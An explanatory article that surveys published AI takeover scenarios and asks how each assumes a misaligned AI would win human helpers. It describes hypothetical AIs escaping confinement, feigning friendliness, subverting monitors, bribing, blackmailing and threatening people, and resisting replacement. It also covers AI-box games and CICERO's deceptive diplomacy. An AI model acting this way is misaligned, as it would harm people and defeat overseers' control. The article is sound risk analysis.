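# How AI takeover scenarios assume the recruitment of human helpers

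## What is an AI takeover scenario, and why does it need human helpers?

An AI takeover scenario is a published story, argument or exercise that describes how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could take control from humanity against its will. These systems are usually misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Researchers, forecasters and government offices write such scenarios to find out whether this loss of control is possible and what might prevent it. In most scenarios, the AI at some point needs a person to sign a lease, wire up a machine, let a visitor through a door or give an order that other people will follow. The scenarios differ widely on whether real people would do these things for an AI, and some barely address the question.

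Sources differ on what counts as AI systems taking control. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky says AI systems defeat humanity only if they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so subtle manipulation does not count. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) also allow for a slower route, in which companies and governments gradually cede control because AI systems are efficient and rivals are using them. On that route, an AI may not need to recruit anyone secretly, since people hand over the work in the ordinary course of business. The problem of human helpers is most serious when the AI must act against people who would stop it if they understood what it was doing.

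### Stories, arguments and exercises

Many takeover scenarios are stories that follow companies and governments through a series of dated events until the AI systems have won or people have stopped them. A well-known recent one is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. Writing a story forces its author to fill gaps. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from a later scenario, in which the United States and China were to agree on a pause in AI development. The writers noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they added an earlier crash programme to build it. Recruitment leaves similar gaps to fill. If the plot includes a warehouse in March, the author has to decide who rents it in February and what that person thinks it is for.

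A story that passes the test is coherent but not necessarily likely. Suppose a plot needs five things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has a chance of about 33% (0.8⁵), and adding another detail cannot raise it. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, brings up the "Linda" problem of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Many people who read a description of Linda judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* made one nightmare vivid and gave no likelihoods for the alternatives.

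The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. Its writers say that describing a scenario in detail can lead the author to overrate it, and that a story does not show which details the author is sure of. They propose to write several scenarios with different starting conditions, which should keep readers from fixing on one future but does not supply the missing probabilities. A reader can consistently find each basic element of a scenario plausible and the whole scenario unlikely, which is the view of *AI 2027* taken in a January post at The NESS (2026), a sceptics' site.

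*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, also leaves estimates of likelihood out of its scope. It describes five futures, including one called "Take-Off" in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. For the first edition, made in 2023, staff combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 possible scenarios. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative, rather than the most probable.

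Any single takeover plot is improbable, but a general argument for the risk doesn't depend on one. Ngo and colleagues hold that deploying power-seeking AI would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody could identify exactly how it would gain power. Their reasoning starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals help with almost any final goal. These include acquiring resources and getting other agents to do what one wants, by manipulating them or forming coalitions with them. If this is right, showing that one particular bribe would fail does little to weaken the argument, because a capable system would try something else.

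But general scenarios often leave out the details of recruitment. In one of the paper's sketches, AI systems design new weapons and then get into the facilities that could make them "via hacking or persuasion techniques". The sketch gives persuasion only that one word and mentions no guard or plant manager who might refuse. The paper presents this as a high-level illustration, so it would be unfair to call the omission a flaw in its argument, but the sketch doesn't help readers judge whether the persuasion would work.

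The remaining form is the tabletop exercise, in which people play governments, companies or AIs and decide between them how a scenario unfolds. Because each player has interests to defend, an exercise can turn up refusals and counter-moves that a lone author, who can make every character cooperate, would have missed. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise because participants follow the incentives of their roles, which makes the result roughly "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody has left an obviously better move unmade. An exercise is weaker evidence about what real people would do, since the players risk nothing and, as the group admits in a note, real actors sometimes act against their own interests out of ignorance or a failure to coordinate. The choice of roles also matters, because an exercise in which nobody plays the courier can't test whether the courier would call the police.

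### What software cannot do for itself

Cold Takes describes an AI that has no body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Such a system could think, write, trade on markets and break into other computers, but it would still lack four things.

An AI attempting a takeover would have no hands, so it would need people to do physical work such as unpacking servers, bolting them into a rack and connecting the power.

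An AI cannot currently own property, so the deed to a building has to name a person or a company with human directors. In Karnofsky's essay, human ownership also helps hide the AI. If human allies rent the servers and buy the land for an "AI headquarters", the site is officially human property, and the authorities may find it hard to detect the danger. The AI would need less of this help than it seems, though. In the essay's notes, Karnofsky points out that a customer can rent server time without showing up in person, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and send the money itself if the other side were willing to deal.

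An AI attempting a takeover would lack physical access. A laboratory keeps its samples in a locked room, and a technician with a badge can open the door. A capable intruder could remotely attack locks that run on networked software, but that method would not work on a guard at a desk.

The AI would also lack authority, meaning the standing to give orders that others obey. A chief executive can put an AI system in charge of approving the company's payments. A forged instruction might do the same, but only until somebody checks it. Ngo and colleagues describe how an AI assistant could gain authority gradually, as people delegate more and more decisions to it until it effectively runs the organisation.

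Robots would eventually do the physical work and provide some of the access that an AI would otherwise need human helpers for, but probably not soon. The hardware is getting cheaper. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan. Yet more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Robots trained in simulation perform well until they meet an obstacle such as a kerb or a small child. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts workshop where a humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to do a loading job that takes a skilled worker about 15. Homes are harder for robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that when the robot maker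 Figure tested its machines on household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, they completed 56% of the trials by the company's own count.

These figures could soon be out of date. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots will proliferate once AI can do the cognitive work that humans do, and that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But the first of those robots would have to come from factories that people own, staff and supply. An AI that acted before robots were widespread would need more human labor than one that waited. Having robots also would not give an AI legal ownership of a building or the authority to give orders there.

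### What the helper knows

A human helper is anyone whose actions advance the AI's plan, knowingly or not. Helpers differ in whether they know that an AI is giving the instructions and whether they know what the task is for.

| | Does not know what the task is for | Knows what the task is for |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know that an AI is behind it | Employee of a front company | Criminal with an anonymous client |
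| Knows that an AI is behind it | Gig worker whom an AI agent hires openly | Convert |

An AI system could get human help through a front company, a legally real business whose staff do not know that an AI controls it. For example, a clerk at a small logistics firm might rent storage space and sign for deliveries of computer equipment, without knowing that her manager, whom she has only dealt with by e-mail, is an AI. She has to trust her employer about as much as any new employee does, and she has reason to, because the firm is registered, has a bank account and pays her every month.

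A man might find a job on a website for odd jobs, openly posted by an AI agent, that pays 30 dollars for photographs of the back entrance of an office building on five evenings. He needs to believe that he will be paid, which the website may guarantee, and that the errand is harmless. Like the clerk, he is an unwitting helper because he does not know what the photographs are for, even though he knows that an AI requested them.

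The usual labels of "unwitting" and "knowing" do not fit a helper who understands the job but not that it serves an AI's bid for power. Suppose an anonymous client offers a burglar cryptocurrency to copy the access cards of a data centre, and explains that associates will use them to seize the machines inside. The burglar takes the client for a rival gang. He worries that the client will cheat him or turn out to be a police officer, so he asks for half the money in advance. He does not have to decide whether to trust an AI, because he does not know that one is involved.

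The convert understands everything that matters. For example, an engineer at an AI company talks with a model for months and comes to think it would govern better than any parliament. She copies it to a server outside the company so that her colleagues can no longer switch it off. She has to trust the AI's character and how it will act after it has won, when it will no longer need her. It is far from obvious what could make a promise about that time credible. Payment in advance or a website's guarantee would not help her much.

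### How the AI gets agreement

What a helper knows is separate from why the helper agrees. Cold Takes lists manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises as ways to recruit allies, and most of these can work on people who know a great deal or very little.

Paid helpers show most clearly that a helper's motive doesn't determine how much they know. The clerk, the photographer and the burglar all work for money, and so might an engineer who copies a model for a large fee while knowing exactly what it intends. She would be a knowing helper but not a convert, because she acts from greed rather than belief. Coerced helpers can also be knowing or unwitting. An accountant who gives in to an anonymous blackmailer may never learn that the blackmailer is an AI, while a minister who receives an open ultimatum from an AI knows who is making the threat. Deception always leaves the helper ignorant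 of something, but that may not be the plan itself. The convert may understand the plan and be wrong about what the AI will do with her afterwards. A volunteer who drives a van for a sham charity may act from deep conviction and still be an unwitting helper.

So a scenario in which "the AI pays people to help" doesn't explain the difficult part, which is how the AI would get people to knowingly help end human control of the world. Paying a clerk to rent a warehouse is easy, and thousands of honest firms do it every day. The objection that people would refuse to help end human control doesn't apply to the clerk, who is never asked to do that.

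The clerk is a risk to the plan for a different reason. If she opens the wrong file and learns who her manager is, she can go straight to the police because she has done nothing wrong, whereas the burglar would have to confess to a burglary.

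## How did the scenarios written before 2025 obtain human hands?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published one of the earliest well-known takeover scenarios in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He imagines an AI that thinks about a million times faster than people and can reach the internet, but has no machinery of its own. It designs materials that commercial laboratories will make to order and ship. The AI then needs somebody to receive the parcels and mix the contents, and the scenario covers this recruitment in a single item of a list. The mixture produces the AI's first microscopic machines, which let it do its own building from then on.

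In Yudkowsky's scenario, the helper can be anyone online whom the AI manages to pay, blackmail or fool with "the right background story". He doesn't choose between these methods, though they produce different kinds of helper. Someone who believes the story, or takes the money without asking questions, is an unwitting helper, while someone who gives in to blackmail is a coerced one who knows that something is wrong and has a grievance against whoever is behind it.

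Yudkowsky guesses that the whole sequence could take about a week. Some of the laboratories advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, so the AI would have a few days at most to find its helper. An AI thinking a million times faster than a human could spend the equivalent of thousands of years choosing a target and rehearsing a story, but the target would still read e-mail at the usual pace and might not see the message for days. Yudkowsky says the plan is only the best he could think of, and he expects that a smarter mind would find a better one.

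The plan needs only one willing person out of everyone online, but each person the AI asks might report it instead. Suppose each stranger has a 1% chance of agreeing, a 1% chance of informing the police, and otherwise ignores the message. The AI then has only an even chance of finding a helper before somebody informs. If the chance of informing is 0.1%, it finds the helper first about ten times out of eleven. (In general the chance is *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the chance of agreement and *q* the chance of informing.) How rarely the request alarms people therefore matters more than how many would agree, and a dull background story may help the AI more than a large fee.

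Yudkowsky used the errand again in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In this version, the AI bribes or persuades a person who "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI". Yudkowsky no longer mentions blackmail, and the helper's ignorance, only a possibility in 2008, is now part of the plan. He is also more confident, writing that a sufficiently powerful system with a reasonable connection to the world "will not find it difficult" to become independent of human infrastructure. He calls the errand a lower bound on what such a system could do, so finding a flaw in it doesn't refute him.

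In the same list he describes a system smart enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery" through any two-way channel. Such a system would hardly need to offer money. But the errand gives no evidence that intelligence can control people to that degree, because the errand works on somebody who thinks the job is ordinary.

Yudkowsky recalls that critics of the early version asked how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He says he heard this less after AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts protein shapes. He mentions no critic who asked about the person with the parcels. Yet the paid mixer had become a stock reply to the objection that computers have no arms and legs. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AI might disempower humanity, mentions this reply alongside "magical" technologies such as nanotechnology, but its author finds it unsatisfying.

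*5 ways to save humanity from a malicious ai* (proto.life, 2021) reports a scenario from Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, in which an AI pays employees of a biotechnology supplier to do small jobs and then combines the results. The workers may or may not know what they are doing. Dividing the job lets each person see less of it, but it also involves more people, and some of them work next to colleagues they can ask about it.

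### Persuasion as a superpower

Nick Bostrom reprinted the mail-order plan in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a wide audience. His own scenario is more general. He lists six "superpowers" that an AI might develop, including social manipulation, which it could use to recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it and persuade governments to adopt a policy.

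The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the social manipulation superpower is therefore better at persuasion than every diplomat, salesman and fraudster put together. This definition makes it very unlikely that a guard would refuse such an AI, but it leaves open whether any AI would acquire the power and whether people can be persuaded to that degree at all.

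Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI, and in the second, it improves itself until it is far more capable than they are. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it has to. In the fourth, it acts openly. Helpers matter most during the covert phase, when the AI is still weak enough for somebody to stop it, but Bostrom doesn't give them names, jobs or reasons for helping. This suits a framework meant to cover many possible takeovers, but a reader can't use it to check any particular one.

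In the opening story of the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a small group of people takes power with an obedient AI called Prometheus. The group, the Omega Team, builds Prometheus in secret inside a technology company and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus earns its first money by doing small jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, where the customers think that people are doing them. The team then sells films that Prometheus makes, and later builds a network of companies and moves into politics. Recruitment is easy because the AI doesn't have to do it. The Omegas are willing from the start, since the project is theirs, and the staff of their companies work for ordinary wages without knowing where the ideas come from.

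Later in the book, Tegmark asks how Prometheus might break out if it wanted to, and in one version it manipulates a single guard. Steve, a member of the team, has recently lost his wife. One night Prometheus appears on the screen as her and persuades him to bring in her old laptop, through which it escapes. Steve knows he is dealing with a machine that his colleagues confine for good reason, and that he is breaking their rules, but he doesn't know he is helping it escape. Of all the recruitments in these early texts, this one best explains why the particular person gives way. It also depends on luck, because the AI needs a bereaved guard who is alone on the night shift.

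### The AI-box games

The scenarios with Bostrom's guards and Tegmark's Steve rest on the belief that one conversation may be enough to win a person's help. People who believe this often cite a game that Yudkowsky first played in 2002. He was arguing with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI on sealed hardware that could only exchange text with its makers, which they called keeping it "in a box". When they said that nothing it typed could make them release it, he offered to play the AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him online for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay 10 dollars. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, the second time for 20 dollars, and both let him out.

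After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try it. Several help the AI. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release it, may not consult friends and may not stop listening. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the person playing the AI can declare that one has arrived and that it works. Other rules handicap the AI. The player may promise anything within the fiction but may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into releasing the AI doesn't count. The player is also only human, so a loss would not prove that a superhuman AI would lose.

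Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. In total, he won three of five games. Even if the games had been independent trials of the same skill, which they were not, this result would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

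The gatekeeper who lost the first high-stakes game later wrote that he had set out not to care about the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. He would bet against Yudkowsky beating anyone with a serious outside reason to win. Despite losing, he still favours boxing AI systems where it makes sense. Someone in the same discussion replied that a guard who gives way 1% of the time limits how safe the box can be. He answered that other measures can make attempts to persuade the guard rarer.

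Outsiders don't know how the games were won, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the outcome. Yudkowsky defends the secrecy by arguing that people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that. He is probably right, but without transcripts outsiders also can't tell whether the winning argument would work on a real guard. For example, later commenters proposed persuading a guard player who takes AI risk seriously to release the "AI" so that the public will take the danger seriously too. That argument could win the game but would show little about how a guard would respond to a real AI. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", though people who cite them usually describe them as stronger than that.

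Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper describes giving in to another player. Someone who started playing in 2013 reported three wins and three losses as the AI by the end of that year.

Even if the wins are genuine, they involve a different kind of helper from the person in the mail-order plan. A gatekeeper knows that an AI is asking and that releasing it may be a disaster, and the AI player isn't allowed to use real money or tricks. The person who handles the parcels knows neither of these things, and the AI gets his help through money and tricks. The games therefore provide almost no support for the mail-order plan, and the plan doesn't depend on them. They are more relevant to Bostrom's guards. Steve's case is in between, since a player who escaped by Prometheus's ruse would have broken the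 rule against tricks.

Yudkowsky also suggested variants, which he left for others to test. In one, the gatekeeper is physically able to free the AI but isn't authorized to, like a night janitor with a phone. In another, several gatekeepers each talk to the AI in private and may report the conversation to the others. The second variant would be more useful for judging takeover scenarios, because under the original rules the gatekeeper has nobody to tell.

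### From a week of small tricks to a year of dependence

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, an experimental model begins to suspect during training that it is Clippy, a villainous AI it has read about. It breaks out because that is what Clippy would do, and it destroys human civilisation within about a month. It uses far more people than Yudkowsky's AI, mostly for a few minutes each. It pays computer owners to hack themselves and buys computing power through "human cutouts", intermediaries who hide the real customer. When a cloud company wants to speak to a customer before approving a large order, Clippy appears on a video call with a synthetic face. The sales representative is only doing her job and doesn't know what the order is for.

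Clippy briefly considers earning money legally through an outsourcing business, which would have been a front company, but rejects the idea because working with people is too slow. This lets Gwern avoid the hardest part of recruitment, keeping helpers loyal and incurious for months. Once Clippy has spread to about a billion devices, it manipulates and threatens people. It posts inflammatory comments in the style of researchers who might expose it, so that their employers fire them. It also writes a personal ideology for every heavy internet user it can reach, and attacks those who are slow to convert by releasing embarrassing material, both real and fabricated.

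Gwern defends this with a long list of things people often fail to do, from eating properly to resisting blackmail. The argument is convincing for passwords, because some of a billion users will always be careless and Clippy can exploit any of them. It is less convincing when the plan depends on one particular factory or laboratory, because a careless person has to be working there at the right time. Late in the story, Clippy manufactures its own hardware and releases microscopic machines against humanity. Gwern doesn't mention who operates the equipment that makes them, so the story accounts for human help with online work but not with physical work, where an AI without robots would need it most.

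Participants in the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote a story in 2023 in which an AI gains human helpers gradually. A company called MegaAI releases an assistant named Friendlyface, which is so useful that nobody wants to be without it. The finance chief admits that each morning she reads the e-mails it has written for her and says "send", sometimes without knowing the recipient. MegaAI builds data centres and then automated factories, largely to the AI's designs, and the few people still essential to the construction know little about its purpose. Everyone knows that an AI is involved but not what its goals are, and they go along because it has made their lives easier and the company rich.

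The writers lengthened one conversation by a few lines after a comment from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In it, the managers meet in the mountains without their devices, and the finance chief complains that they have all become puppets. The chief executive replies that depending on the AI is no problem as long as it keeps helping. The managers reassure one another, and Friendlyface has no dialogue anywhere in the story. A board could plausibly persuade itself this way, and the writers don't have to invent superhumanly persuasive speech. The writers say in a note that they drastically simplified such discussions, though they doubt that a more realistic version would end differently.

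### How much persuading, and who refuses

| Scenario | Helpers | Space given to winning them | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* | At least one stranger | One item in a list | None |
| *AGI Ruin* | One stranger | Part of a sentence | None |
| Bostrom's four phases | Unspecified | The definition of a superpower | None |
| Tegmark's breakout | One guard | A scene with dialogue | None |
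| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Paid users, intermediaries, sales staff, later much of the internet | A clause or a joke each | Some people hold out, and the AI attacks them |
| The Friendlyface story | Millions of users and a company board | Most of the story | Several, all without effect |

An AI's words to a helper appear in only two places in these texts, Tegmark's scene with the dead wife and Clippy's small talk with the sales representative about cheap webcams and office furniture. The authors mostly report that persuasion happened and leave the reader to assume that a superhuman mind would find the right words.

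In 2008 Yudkowsky could reasonably assume that an AI would find a human helper. He was answering people who thought that an AI without hands was harmless, and one possible errand was enough to show that they were wrong. Later writers made the same assumption with growing confidence but little new evidence. By 2014 recruiting humans had become one use of a power greater than that of all civilisation, and by 2022 Yudkowsky described the AI's whole route to independence as not difficult. The box games, which were the nearest thing to a test, predate all of these texts.

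Only the Friendlyface story gives much space to people who refuse. When the company releases the assistant, the head of the safety team resigns and warns the press. Her warning reaches the public early enough to matter, but people like the product and don't believe her. Her successor loses his job after documents appear that accuse him of working with competitors. The finance chief leaves and cannot find other work. Magazine reporters investigate, a rival company accuses the assistant of hacking it, and a few desperate people attack data centres.

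## How do the general arguments say an AI could recruit allies in large numbers?

According to the general arguments, AI systems with enough to offer and enough time to look would find somebody to help them. These arguments don't predict who that would be, whereas a story about a particular takeover has to include a specific helper. Holden Karnofsky makes the general claim at the largest scale in a 2022 essay on Cold Takes. He assumes that people somehow keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity, and asks whether such systems could succeed.

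Karnofsky's first premise is that there could be a very large number of AI copies. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Training it takes about 10³⁰ computer operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, so he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

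Karnofsky deliberately assumes human-level ability. Bostrom's AI wins people over because it is more persuasive than the rest of civilisation combined, whereas each of Karnofsky's AIs might be no more persuasive than a good salesman. But a hundred thousand of them, less than 0.1% of the total, could each spend a year getting to know one possible helper. Having so many copies would let the AIs be patient and choose from many targets, but it wouldn't help them keep the recruitment secret. If one person in a thousand reported being approached, a hundred thousand approaches would produce about a hundred reports.

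The second premise is that the copies are vulnerable. They run on servers that people own, and if their intentions became obvious, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. So the AIs need an "AI headquarters" where they can safely run servers and factories. The third premise is that human allies can set up this headquarters by renting servers and acquiring property in the allies' own names. From there, the AIs would earn more money, recruit more allies and develop weapons, until people hesitated to attack the site for the same reason they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky expects that by then outsiders would notice that something was wrong but might not grasp how serious it was.

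In Karnofsky's argument, recruiting allies is one of several ways AIs could get a headquarters. They might also fake their work for a company and secretly use its servers for themselves, or defend some territory with military drones that people had already let them operate. Allies matter more in his second scenario, which needs only a few of them but would be hard to carry out without them. In it, people cautiously give human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers. A single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruits a few people and has them acquire more computing power until they are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, the operation might look like a trading firm.

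### Which methods Karnofsky explains

Karnofsky says AIs could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises. He barely explains how manipulation would work. In his best example of deception, the AIs have people manufacture robots with hidden back doors without asking them for anything unusual, and some of those people are simply doing their jobs.

He says a little more about threats, which the AIs would make against political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. He doesn't specify what the AIs would threaten them with, or why a minister would obey instead of calling the security service.

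In Karnofsky's example of such a promise, the AIs tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge, and "we'll treat you better when we do". He calls the promise genuine, but a recruit can't see the AI's intentions. A genuine promise is also hard to reconcile with another part of the essay, where Karnofsky expects victorious AIs to run the world entirely according to their own goals, which might have nothing to do with human values. An AI like that could still keep a promise to a few helpers, since doing so would take very little of its resources, but it would need some reason to.

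Payment is the recruitment method that Karnofsky explains best, though he doesn't include it in his list. His AIs give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money, which they could plausibly provide because they have the skills of scientists, engineers and traders. A person who leases out a warehouse in return for a profitable trading strategy doesn't need to believe anything about the distant future. But payment explains why someone would lease out the warehouse better than it explains why they would stay silent once the tenants started making weapons.

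### Why an AI might court governments

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay with him, gives a more political account in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview. He argues that the AIs' need for allies depends on when they act. AIs that have secretly subverted the software meant to monitor them can wait while people, believing the systems are safe, build factories, robots and eventually an automated army, which one day ignores an order. These people are unwitting helpers, and the AIs only have to persuade them that the product is safe.

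If AIs act early, perhaps because newer models might replace them or somebody might find them out, they have to bargain with people. Shulman first suggests that an AI could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and use it to hire people online, including criminals, under false pretenses. Patel objects that somebody has to turn up in person to open a bank account. Shulman concedes that an AI couldn't build a national army with stolen money, and treats hiring as a way to get small, covert, illegal jobs done.

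Shulman expects much more from governments. An AI that has escaped its developers could approach a country that is behind in the technology, such as North Korea or Russia, and offer to help it catch up in return for workers and server farms. He says there "obviously would be trust issues", so the AI would hand over some things with "verifiable immediate benefits". It could also point out that another government may accept if this one refuses.

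That last argument is strong. If an AI approaches ten governments and each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35%. But a government that refuses can also show the leading powers the offer as proof that their AI has escaped, and ask for something in return.

Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replies that the AI would have respectable arguments. It could say that it never voted for the officials it is supposed to obey, that it has nothing against humans as such, and that it could easily treat its partners well afterwards. It could also threaten a leader's life, or a whole country with a weapon that could kill most of its people. A leader who otherwise faced certain death might accept the AI's promise of good treatment, even though nobody could check it.

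Threats on that scale can't explain the first recruits, though, because the AI must have the weapon before it can threaten anyone with it, and it probably needs human help to get it. When Patel brings up propaganda from a superhuman chatbot, Shulman answers that "there's a lot of resistance to persuasion" and that propaganda would be only one tool among several. He also notes that the more an AI can strengthen the allies it has, the fewer it needs.

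Patel offers Lyndon Johnson as evidence that shrewd people can misjudge an ally. For decades Johnson convinced southern conservatives that he was on their side, and they promoted him until he had the power to do the opposite of what they wanted. The example is a good one, but Johnson's patrons had years of conduct to judge him by. It therefore fits an assistant that has served a foreign ministry well for ten years better than an escaped AI that contacts the ministry with no such record.

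Shulman puts the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. His estimate isn't higher partly because he considers the conspiring AIs' position "astonishingly difficult". While people still control training, the AIs have to keep producing whatever people rate highly, including good plans for suppressing an AI rebellion.

### People who help without being asked to join

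In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people giving AI systems influence because they want to use the systems. He imagines extremely clever chimpanzees that can design vaccines, win elections and make billions of dollars for anyone who gives them the right incentives, but would seize power if they saw a good opportunity. Some people would use them anyway. Others would then feel pressure to do the same, because a candidate who refused the chimps' advice would lose to one who took it.

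Carlsmith thinks that AI could attract people in a similar way even if they know about the danger. A campaign manager might give such a system access to her party's accounts because she wants to win an election, and nobody has asked her to betray anyone. She may know that systems of this kind sometimes seek power, but bet that hers won't. If it does, she is still an unwitting helper, even though she knew the risk.

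An AI that wants people to deploy it also has a reason to behave well in tests. Carlsmith adds that it has a reason to appeal to people's moral concern for AI systems, whether or not that concern is justified. Shulman's AI does this when it complains that it never got a vote. Such an appeal could persuade people to help the AI because they think it is being treated unjustly.

Carlsmith is more cautious than Karnofsky about whether the AIs would get what they want. He calls the step from seeking power to keeping it "non-trivial". An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AI systems of their own. Such systems could also make recruitment harder, because a landlord who gets an odd offer from a generous tenant could ask his own assistant whether it looks like a fraud. Karnofsky rules this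 out by assuming that the AIs coordinate, so the landlord's assistant would presumably not warn him.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) distinguish soft power, which works by appeal and prestige, from hard power, which works by coercion. Their examples of soft power include media campaigns, AI girlfriends and boyfriends, and religions led by AI. Hard power includes violence and economic threats, and deception helps with both kinds of power. These suggestions could fill some of the gap that Karnofsky leaves under "manipulation", but the evidence for them is thin. The paper supports the idea of an AI-led religion by noting that AI systems have already given sermons, but people who listen to an AI's sermon would not necessarily break the law for it.

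The same paper has better evidence that an AI can win allies with promises it will break. Meta built a system called CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players form alliances to conquer a map, and tried to train it to be honest. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But *Diplomacy* players have to ally with somebody, while a foreign ministry can refuse an alliance. The players also know that betrayal is part of the game and lose nothing serious if they choose badly.

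### What the allies of Cortés wanted

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post, Daniel Kokotajlo uses historical conquests to argue that a small force can conquer a far larger society with only moderate advantages in technology and cunning, provided that it finds local allies. Shulman also uses these conquests as an analogy for AI takeover. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he later read three long books on the subject and stood by his view.

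Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made his final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so his allies made up about 99% of the army. Allies had also saved him from destruction earlier, when the Aztecs drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He took shelter in the city of Tlaxcala, which then joined him in a general uprising.

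Francisco Pizarro brought only 168 soldiers to Peru. The Inca emperor let him approach because Pizarro promised to come in peace with gifts and useful information. An AI would offer roughly the same things. Pizarro took the emperor hostage, gave orders through him, and later worked with Inca generals and a puppet ruler. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, exploited local conflicts around the Indian Ocean to capture its most important ports.

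The allies had their own reasons for fighting, so Cortés didn't have to give them any. Many resented Aztec rule, and Tlaxcala had already been thinking about revolt. In the discussion of a later talk, Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a commenter points out that the peoples of the region were often hostile to one another and looked for partners against whoever was strongest. The Tlaxcalans got some of what they might have hoped for, including a favoured status under Spanish rule, but the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

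Kokotajlo mostly credits the conquistadors' diplomatic skill for winning their allies' trust, and he thinks they had gained that skill from earlier conquests. In the talk he gives a more useful explanation, that "military takeover is a diplomatic process" in which each victory attracts allies for the next battle. On this view, an ally only has to expect Cortés to win soon, and needn't trust his plans for the next twenty years. The Tlaxcalans greatly outnumbered the beaten force they took in, and could reasonably have thought they were the senior partner. Allies could also leave, as some did.

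This part of the analogy carries over to AI quite well. A government losing a war might accept an AI's help without trusting what it said about its long-term intentions. The government would know that it was dealing with an AI and what the next battle was for, but not that it was helping to end its own independence. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers while obedient humans put down rebellions by the others. This scenario fits the governments Shulman describes much better than the landlord Karnofsky describes, because the landlord is not fighting a war.

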